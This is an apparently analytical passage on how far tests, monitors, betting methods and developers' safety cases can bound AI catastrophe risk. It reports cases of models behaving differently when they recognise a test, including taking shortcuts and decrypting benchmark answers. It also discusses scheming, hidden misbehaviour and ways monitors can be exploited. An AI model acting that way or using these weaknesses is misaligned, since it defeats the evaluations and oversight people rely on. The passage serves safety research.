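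All of these results concern the worst case. According to Srivastava, they do not imply that ordinary trained models contain hidden triggers. The results assume that the unsafe model is indistinguishable from the safe one when the trigger is absent, and that the evaluator sees neither real use nor the model's internals. The first assumption fails if a model mentions in its reasoning that it suspects a test.

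### How well current models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

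This experiment measured what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted. Studies of models' internal activity come closer to measuring that. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding actions. Anthropic found such signs in less than 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the study.

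A model's words are an incomplete guide to whether it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 does not always verbalise its awareness of a test. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reports an extreme case in a small Llama model. Its internal activity separated tests from real use better than that of any of the other ten models in the study, yet it answered a direct question correctly only 51% of the time. Manek also found that recognition does not rise steadily with model size. In the Gemma 2 family, the internal signal weakened as the models got larger.

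Sometimes a test becomes useless once the model recognises it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for crimes. The model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic no longer trusted the results to show how the model would behave in similar real situations.

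### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments find that telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

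Researchers have also altered models' awareness of being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehaviour and adding such reasoning reduced it. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that inhibiting one of a model's internal representations of "testing" moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random controls had much smaller effects.

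By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real tasks. In both settings, an agent had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real tasks was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

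*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two further studies that found little effect. In one, only five of 25 models changed their rate of compliance with requests by more than one percentage point depending on whether they seemed to be observed. In the other, models' stated awareness of being evaluated had a limited effect on their behavior.

These studies measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) objects to reporting a single overall rate, because different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently.

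Developers don't always report how awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that internal awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little information about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so a reader cannot tell how to correct the audit's results.

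A 1% prior for test-dependent behaviour would therefore be far too low for some current models when the misbehaviour is minor, such as taking shortcuts. None of the experiments found catastrophic behaviour, and they give no comparable number for it.

Models showed internal signs of recognising tests in only 26% of coding problems, but this doesn't mean that testing would catch rare failures. If 74% of tests really passed for real use, 3,000 clean ones would practically rule out a model that fails in a tenth of its real uses. If the model fails in only one real use in 10,000, however, 3,000 tests have about a 20% chance of catching it, and clean results lower a 1% prior probability of such a failure only to 0.8%. A model could also misbehave only when it is nearly certain that a situation is real. It could do this without recognising every test, as long as it found some real situations that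 no test resembles.

### Claims that survive a difference between tests and use

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the difference between a model's behaviour in test-like and in realistic contexts. They prove that an average over both kinds of context cannot reveal this difference. A model that always behaves well in test-like contexts and never in realistic ones has the same average, one half, as a model that behaves well half the time in both, so the evaluator has to score the two kinds of context separately.

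If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, the effect on a safety claim depends on the claim's form. If a model produces something harmful in a test, the claim that it can do so holds whatever happens in use. An upper bound on the failure rate also holds if failures are more likely in the test than in real use, as they apparently were for Hsu and Arnesen's six models. Upper bounds on behaviour the model can suppress during tests are the most vulnerable. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes in 5% of tests, which satisfies a limit of 10%. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25%.

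A tester can raise the upper bound on the failure rate by the most that real use could add, as with uses that the tests omit. For a claim of one failure in 1,000, this allowance has to be well below 0.1 percentage points, but the differences reported so far are as large as tens of percentage points. The tester also has to estimate the allowance from situations that the model takes for real use, so the original problem remains.

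Models can also mistake real use for a test. According to a comment in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, models suspected a test less often in some simulated deployments than in actual deployment, where tool errors and other surprises can make them suspicious.

### What betting adds

A sceptic can test for such differences by betting, without fixing the number of tests in advance. Using peralice's figures, suppose the sceptic bets against the hypothesis that Fable 5.2 takes the shortcut in at most 7% of runs when the prompt does not mention a benchmark. If the true rate is 34% and the sceptic bets on that rate, the starting capital grows twentyfold after about ten runs on average. Showing in the same way that a failure rate is above 0.0001 when it is really 0.001 would take about 2,100 uses.

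Defensive forecasts can stay calibrated even against a hostile Reality, but only on outcomes that someone observes. The sceptic's capital also changes only when someone observes and scores an outcome. If a model behaves perfectly until the last bet, the sceptic ends with a large and valid gain against the hypothesis that the model was failing during the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves in general that a guarantee earned under observation does not extend past the end of that observation.

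No notion of probability establishes how a model's observed behaviour relates to its unobserved behaviour. A Bayesian prior can express a belief about this relationship, a frequentist coverage guarantee can assume it, and a game-theoretic sceptic can test it wherever both kinds of behaviour are visible. The evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internals, limits on what the model can do, or continued observation in real use.

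## Statistical guarantees from monitoring after release

Tests before release describe a system and its users as they were at the time. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that the users, the model, and the documents and tools it consults can change afterwards. Continued observation can show whether an earlier claim still holds. If a monitor detects a change, Xie writes, the developer may have to suspend the old guarantee and build a new one.

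Some monitors check a single conversation or task and raise an alarm if it seems to be going wrong. Others track all uses over time for signs that the system or its users have changed. Both kinds can come with statistical guarantees, but most of these limit false alarms, while a safety claim depends on limiting missed failures.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Many monitors give each conversation a safety score and raise an alarm if it falls below a threshold. The score might be a second model's estimate of the probability that the answers are harmless. Conformal methods set the threshold using calibration data (past cases with known outcomes), and their guarantees hold even if the scores are poor. The original method, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability, such as 90%. Conformal risk control extends this method to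 other errors, including false alarms.

Suppose a developer has scores for 999 harmless conversations and wants to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in future. The developer sets the threshold at the 50th-lowest of these scores and flags any conversation that scores below it. If the next harmless conversation is exchangeable with the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if its score is among the 50 lowest, which has a probability of 5%.

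The general rule comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(errors in the calibration data + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of calibration cases and ε is the target error rate. The extra 1 treats the next case as an error, because its outcome is still unknown. According to *ReCIRC* (2026), the resulting guarantee is nearly tight under mild conditions. In the example, the average false alarm rate is at least 4.8%, so the developer should expect a rate close to the 5% limit.

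The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as over future conversations. A developer has only one set, and in this example almost half of the possible sets give a threshold with an actual false alarm rate above 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the developer must set the threshold to flag only 38 of the 999 conversations instead of 49.

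The ranking argument fails if new cases differ from the calibration data. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026), coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer, although the questions had not changed.

The same method can limit missed failures if it is calibrated on failures. Under the rule in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed with n₀ recorded failures is 1/(n₀ + 1), and only if the monitor catches them all. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% therefore takes at least 99 recorded failures. For a catastrophe that has never happened, n₀ is zero, so the rule guarantees nothing. A developer could calibrate on staged or milder failures instead, but would then have to assume that real catastrophes produce similar monitor scores.

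### What a long-run average allows

Online conformal methods do without exchangeability by adjusting the threshold after every case. In the method that Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, a setting a controls how permissive the threshold is. After case t it changes to

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the method made an error and 0 if it didn't. An error makes the method much stricter, and every case without an error makes it slightly more permissive. Adding up the changes over T cases gives

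number of errors = αT + (a₁ − aₜ₊₁)/γ, with t = T.

When the setting is below 0, the method is so cautious that it cannot make an error, so the setting never falls below −γ. The number of errors therefore exceeds αT by at most a₁/γ + 1, even if an opponent chooses the data.

For a monitor that blocks answers, an error would be a harmful answer that gets through. Suppose the system is used 4,000 times a week, the target is one error in 1,000 uses, the setting starts at 0.001 and γ is 0.005. The guarantee then allows at most 209 errors in a year of 208,000 uses.

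Those errors need not be spread evenly over the year. If the first 51 weeks pass without an error, the setting drifts up to 1, its most permissive value. An attacker could then get about 200 harmful answers in a row before the monitor blocks everything. The error rate in that last week would be 5%, or 50 times the target, but the year as a whole would still satisfy the guarantee. A step size ten times larger would cut the burst to about 20 answers, but the threshold would swing more after each error. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, bounds errors over shorter periods, although turning this into a bound on short-term coverage requires assumptions about how smoothly the scores are distributed.

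The method also needs feedback after every case on whether it made an error. For safety monitors this feedback rarely arrives in time, as Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, developed a method that needs far fewer labels. For each prompt, it either outputs a set of possible categories or requests the true category, and it gets no feedback on whether its outputs were right.

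The test used 8,584 ordinary prompts and 6,404 adversarial ones, which disguised harmful requests. There were 14 categories, "safe" and 13 kinds of risk. The underlying classifier, trained only on ordinary prompts, was 79% accurate on those and 59% accurate on the adversarial ones. The method requested the true category for about 5% of prompts. With its coverage parameter at 0.75 and 64 possible thresholds, its sets contained the right category for 72% of the adversarial prompts, counting every request for a label as a miss. The sets contained three categories on average.

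The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this result, guaranteeing an expected coverage of only about 48% for 6,404 prompts and these settings. The gap between the guarantee and the parameter shrinks with the cube root of the number of prompts, so reducing it to one in 1,000 would take about 130 billion prompts. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm, but only if the attacker fixes all the prompts in advance rather than choosing them in response to the monitor's decisions.

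A monitor can have high coverage and still miss every failure. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that always outputs "safe" has 99.9% coverage. A developer who wants a guarantee about harmful prompts has to measure coverage on those prompts separately.

### Betting that nothing has changed

A conformal test martingale is a bet against exchangeability. It asks whether the stream of uses still behaves as it did before. For each new score, the monitor calculates a p-value from its rank among all scores so far, with small values for unusual scores. If the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bettor stakes money on small ones, for example by multiplying the capital by

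0.5/√p

at each step. This factor is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1, and its average is exactly 1 if the p-values are evenly spread. The alarm sounds when a starting capital of 1 reaches 20, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software with a stricter limit of 0.1%, which corresponds to a capital of 1,000.

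The bettor has to bet only on the p-values and ignore the scores. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that no nontrivial bet on the scores is fair under every exchangeable distribution, so a bettor who used the full data could never gain or lose capital.

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but a harmless change, such as a new group of users, can set it off. The absence of an alarm is even less informative about safety, because a model that has failed at a constant rate since its release produces an exchangeable stream, with no change to detect. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that some real changes also leave the p-values evenly spread, so no bet on the p-values can detect these changes, even if the monitor's designer knew the original distribution perfectly.

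Slow detection also lets scores from after a change build up in the pool that the monitor compares new scores with, a problem described in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026). Suppose a change comes after 1,000 ordinary scores, and every later score is more extreme than all of them. The first later score has a p-value of about 0.001 and multiplies the capital by about 16. After 1,000 later scores, a typical new one has a p-value of about 0.25 and leaves the capital unchanged. A change this large would set off the alarm at once, but a small one may come to look normal before the alarm goes off. The monitor can instead compare every score with a fixed set from before release, with a penalty for the uncertainty in that set.

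Leong used a fixed reference in this way, but with a standard statistical test instead of a bet. The experiment covered 800 simulated streams across four safety classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of cases, the monitor detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without one. With a window of 100 prompts, detection took about 40 prompts on average. But most of the changes replaced harmless prompts with mainly harmful ones, which is far easier to detect than one more failure in 1,000 uses. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, the false alarm rate was 5.4 times higher unless Leong reset the threshold using representative data.

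### A monitor that shares scores with the system it watches

A system that keeps learning after release can learn the wrong things, so its developer may want a monitor that stops harmful updates. The prediction errors that drive the learning are an obvious signal to monitor. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on forecasts of quantities such as weather and electricity use. A small program corrected a fixed model's forecasts, and a conformal test martingale monitored the program's errors.

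Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the values used to score them, and one unusual value affected 96 scores in a row. To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated streams in which nothing changed and the program did not learn. Each experiment had 60 runs of 20,000 steps, with the alarm set for a 5% chance of ever sounding. The capital crossed the alarm level in 2 or 3 runs when forecasts shared no outcomes, as the theory allows, but in 58 or 59 runs when outcomes overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee in this simulation, but Han and colleagues could not prove that it does so for a system that learns.

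Learning also caused the opposite error. After a lasting change in the data, the program adapted so quickly that its errors soon looked normal. A related detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the original fixed model's errors, but in none when it monitored the adapting program's errors.

The response to an alarm could also do damage. In one set of 450 runs, an alarm made the program partly reset itself, and the forecasts went out of control in 60 runs, compared with one without the reset. Han and colleagues studied one kind of adapting program and no language models, but a monitor that rescores a whole conversation after every message also produces overlapping scores. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) avoids assuming exchangeability, but it requires a model that predicts the next step from everything that has happened so far,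 so that the monitor can bet against those predictions.

### E-valuator and the direction of its guarantee

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, bet on a single task instead of a stream. An AI agent works through the task in steps, and a second model, the verifier, scores each step. The hypothesis under test is that the run will succeed. After t steps, the bettor's capital is

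Mₜ = (probability of these scores in a failed run)/(probability of these scores in a successful run).

This is a likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores, so the scores may depend on one another. With an error limit of 5%, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20, and the agent can stop before it wastes more work.

The 5% limits the share of successful runs that the monitor stops, but not the share of failed runs that it misses. So while an alarm is evidence that a run will fail, the absence of an alarm is not evidence that it will succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false alarm rate of zero.

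Nobody knows the two probabilities in the formula, so the researchers estimate their ratio from past runs. Because the estimate may be wrong, they replace the alarm level of 20 with one based on the highest capital reached in each of a set of successful runs. Setting this level with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5% requires at least 59 successful runs. For a rate of at most 0.1%, it requires 2,995, the same number as in a test without failures. With fewer runs, the method sets the alarm level to infinity, so the guarantee holds but the monitor never raises an alarm.

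This step is needed even when the verifier is well calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues imagine a verifier that correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. About half of all successful runs come from the first group, so a monitor that flags every run with a chance of 1% or less, in order to keep false alarms below 1%, would stop about half of the successful runs.

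Their experiments covered six sets of mathematics problems and general questions, and a failure was a wrong final answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they compared methods with a false alarm limit of 40%:

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, with a threshold set on successful runs | 12% | 36% |
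| Estimated likelihood ratio, with a randomised version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier score without adjustment | 60% | 84% |

E-valuator caught the most failures among the methods that kept to the limit, but it missed 22% of them, even though the limit allowed it to stop up to 40% of successful runs. If a model fails once in 1,000 uses and a monitor catches 78% of the failures, about one use in 4,500 ends in an undetected failure.

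Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can limit missed failures instead by swapping the two hypotheses. The user then needs failed runs to set the alarm level, again at least 59 for a limit of 5%, and these runs must resemble later failures.

### Simple thresholds compared with bets

Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm as soon as a score falls below a fixed threshold. They set this threshold in two ways, with conformal risk control and with the stricter method that limits the error rate with high confidence. They also ran two versions of E-valuator, one with the theoretical alarm level and one with the level based on past runs. All four monitors used the same scores and calibration data.

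In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model worked through mathematics problems step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and the Mistral model solved 26%. The monitors kept their false alarm guarantees, except for the version of E-valuator with the theoretical level, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model. Ville's inequality applies to the true likelihood ratio, but this version used an estimate.

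The E-valuator monitors caught more wrong solutions, but the simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a solution. These averages include only the failures each monitor caught, so the simple thresholds may look faster partly because they missed some of the hard cases. For a monitor meant to stop harm in progress, an early alarm can be more useful than a later, slightly more reliable one.

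In the second experiment, the monitors looked for harmful answers. The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistical method. Monitors using a verifier trained to judge unfinished answers caught nearly all harmful answers in one data set. Monitors using a general safety classifier caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people tried to make a model misbehave. The false alarm guarantee held in both cases. On the mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the Mistral model's own word probabilities, which take little compute, reduced the share of wrong solutions caught from over 90% to about 50%, at a false alarm limit of 30%.

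Schirmer and colleagues also set thresholds to limit missed failures, and knew of no other monitoring tool for language models that offers such a guarantee. The guarantee held in their tests on mathematics, where wrong solutions are common, but low miss rates came with many false alarms.

### The first catastrophe and its warning signs

A monitor that counts catastrophes cannot raise an alarm before the first one. Suppose a developer claims a rate of at most one in a million uses, and a sceptic bets that the rate is two in a million. Each catastrophe doubles the sceptic's capital. If the sceptic is right, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 8 million uses and 16 catastrophes. A sceptic who bets on a rate of one in 10,000 can reach 20 with a single catastrophe, as long as it occurs within about the first 16,000 uses. This alarm comes too late to prevent the first catastrophe, but it can prevent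 more. Releasing a model in stages, at a pace set by conservative Bayesian bounds, would also limit how many people a late alarm affects.

Monitors like E-valuator can act sooner if the scores fall before the harm occurs. This is plausible for an agent that needs many steps to cause damage. Such monitors help little if a single command does the damage.

Another option is to count near misses, such as dangerous actions that a safeguard blocked. Suppose near misses normally occur once in 10,000 uses, and one near miss in 100 becomes a catastrophe. If the rate of near misses doubles, a sceptic who bets that it has doubled multiplies their starting capital by 20 after roughly 80,000 uses and 16 near misses. The expected number of catastrophes over those uses is 0.16.

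This early warning depends on knowing how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe, which can only be learned slowly from ordinary monitoring. Suppose 3 million uses produce 300 near misses and no catastrophe. By the rule of three, at most 1% of near misses become catastrophes. Multiplying this by the near-miss rate gives an upper bound of one catastrophe in a million uses. Counting near misses hasn't improved the bound, because the rule of three gives the same one directly from 3 million uses without a catastrophe. Near misses improve it only if the developer has other evidence about what follows them, for example from thousands of near misses staged in a secure environment that resemble real ones.

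Counting near misses also assumes that catastrophes have warning signs. A model that behaves well until it is nearly certain that it is not being tested could cause a catastrophe without any earlier near misses. The count can also mislead if a developer retrains a model until the near misses stop, because it will fall to zero whether the retraining removed the danger or only its visible signs.

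## How safety cases and risk reports state their confidence

Developers rarely put a number on the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its models' own misaligned actions are typical. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

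These ratings rank risks without measuring them. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1% and another may take it to mean one in a million, and nobody can tell from the April rating how much the risk had grown. Nobody can check the ratings for calibration either, because "very low" doesn't correspond to any frequency. Of the three notions of probability, only the Bayesian one fits, because the ratings don't come from a sampling procedure with known coverage or from a bet. But they are Bayesian only in the loose sense that they express someone's belief. A calculated posterior would also need a stated prior and likelihoods.

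### The claims in a current risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Misalignment here means a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It is pervasive if it affects the model's behaviour in most situations, and context-dependent if it appears only in some.

| Claim | Anthropic's wording | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
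| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | "unlikely" | Belief about existing models |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "low" | Probability combined with severity |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment | "very unlikely" | Belief about existing models |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment | "low" | Probability combined with severity |
| 5. Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | "likely" | Belief that tests could partly check |
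| 6. Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | "somewhat likely" | Belief that tests could partly check |
| 7. Threat modelling | "sufficient" | Judgement of completeness |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | "low" | Belief about people's skills and motives |

Claims 1 and 3 are about models that already exist, so each is either true or false, and only a Bayesian can give it a probability. Claims 5 and 6 come closest to being testable by a frequentist. A developer could stage harmful actions and put an upper bound on the share that the safeguards miss, but it can't stage a form of misalignment that it doesn't know about. Claim 7 has no probability attached, although a missing threat would undermine the overall rating even if the other claims held.

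Anthropic supports claim 3 with four arguments. From two of them it concludes that severe pervasive misalignment is "unlikely", and from the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". From all four together it concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely". Several weak arguments can together support a stronger conclusion than any of them supports alone, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

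### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that, as a best guess, the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the effectiveness of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

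The doubt about Anthropic's methods makes its rating weaker evidence. Suppose those methods produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 60% of the time when it is higher. A regulator who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is higher should lower that figure only to about 14% after reading the report.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The power to veto can still bias the public record, because readers see only the reviews that developers allow to be published.

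METR has more than once accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the evidence for it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR based its agreement partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is only weak evidence against rare catastrophes.

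In a separate February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. If 16 randomly chosen employees all give the same answer, the 95% upper bound on the share of all employees who would disagree is 17%, and even a unanimous staff can be wrong about a model's abilities.

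METR (2026) objected to the size and framing of the survey, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In Bayesian terms, METR ended with a posterior similar to Anthropic's but gave the survey a likelihood ratio close to 1.

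METR had extensive access to non-public data when it reviewed the August report's section on the same subject. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

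### Assurance 2.0

Attaching probabilities to the steps of a safety case's argument can make confidence in the case more explicit. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They applied Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a hypothetical case for the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

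The method has three stages. The developer first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the claims below it, with evidence at the bottom. The developer and outside critics then look for "defeaters", specific doubts that would undermine a step, resolve as many as they can, and decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. The analyst gives probabilities to the lowest-level claims, and combines them into a probability for the top one, only after the argument has passed these checks.

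Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence as a degree of belief, which is the Bayesian view of probability. Barrett and colleagues explain confidence with the example of a weather forecaster who is 95% confident in a prediction of sunshine because such predictions have been wrong one time in 20. The forecaster's 95% comes from a track record, but developers have no comparable record of past AI safety cases and their outcomes, so they cannot check whether their own 95% is calibrated.

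A posterior probability may also be high mainly because the prior was high. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares the probability of a claim before and after the evidence, for example by subtracting the prior from the posterior. If the evidence raises the probability from 94% to 95%, the difference is one percentage point, and nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

Some of the probabilities concern future events, such as whether a company would take its model offline within a day of an emergency. To estimate these, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's estimates and revise their own. They had the language model GPT-4o-mini play all 50 experts, in roles such as economist or policy analyst, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, this panel was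 better calibrated than the site's forecasters, although it gave less extreme probabilities.

They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to the cyber case. It gave seven probabilities of 62–73%, including the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round fine-tuning (further training). Across ten repetitions, the standard deviations were 4 to 7 percentage points. This small variation shows that the procedure is repeatable, but its answers could still be wrong, because 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Good calibration on Metaculus questions is also only indirect evidence that the panel can judge doubts of this kind.

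The chance that none of the eight defeaters held would be about 0.03% if they were independent, but could be as high as 27% if they depended on one another as strongly as possible. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers could remove most of these doubts with more work on the safety case.

To combine the probabilities, they illustrate two methods with a claim that the developer could take the system offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This requires three things to go well: detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the system down. As an example, they give these probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. Leaving aside the further doubt about delays between the steps, the two methods give:

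- **Product:** 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43%. This assumes that the three claims are independent.
- **Sum of doubts:** 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 30%. This is the lowest possible value, whatever the dependence between the claims.

Adding up the doubts about each claim gives the exact doubt about all of them together only when no two claims can fail together. Barrett and colleagues say the sum is exact when the failures are independent, but in that case the confidence that all the claims hold is the product of the confidences in each.

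They applied both methods to a fragment of the case with seven components, and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every component. They expect this to be very hard for claims about the future. A complete safety case would have many more components. With 70, each would need about 99.93% confidence. Even then, the remaining 5% doubt would dominate the worst-case risk under the bound x + y − xy.

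Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values the method produces. They recommend using it to compare versions of an argument and to find the parts that most need work.

### Arguments that share an assumption

In the shutdown example, all the claims have to be true. A developer can also offer several arguments for the same conclusion, any one of which would be enough. Suppose there are three, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is

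0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

If all the doubt comes from one assumption that the three arguments share, the chance that all three fail is 10%, the same as for any one of them. Even a small amount of shared doubt has a large effect. If the shared assumption has a 1% chance of being false, and the rest of each argument's 10% doubt is independent, the chance that all three fail is about 1.07%, nearly 11 times the 0.1% under full independence.

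Dependence matters much less when the conclusion needs every claim to be true. Three such claims with 10% doubt each have a total doubt of 27% if they are independent and at most 30% otherwise. Wrongly assuming independence therefore understates the total doubt only slightly here, but may understate it a hundredfold when each argument is meant to be enough on its own.

The four arguments for Anthropic's claim 3 are meant to reinforce one another. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, the training process and an alignment assessment. Much of this evidence is that nobody observed misbehaviour, which supports the claim only if models cannot hide it. Claim 1 is that models are "unlikely" to have covert capabilities strong enough to do so, and Anthropic lists the possibility that this is wrong among the report's limitations.

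Suppose "unlikely" means 10%, and an analyst who has not seen the four arguments would give severe pervasive misalignment a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the evidence would rule out misalignment in a model that could not hide it. The analyst should then end with a probability of about 2%, because a misaligned model might be able to hide it. More evidence of the same kind would not lower this figure. METR's agreement is not fully independent support, since it also rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

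### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a usable understanding of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked both, and lacking either would be enough for the conclusion.

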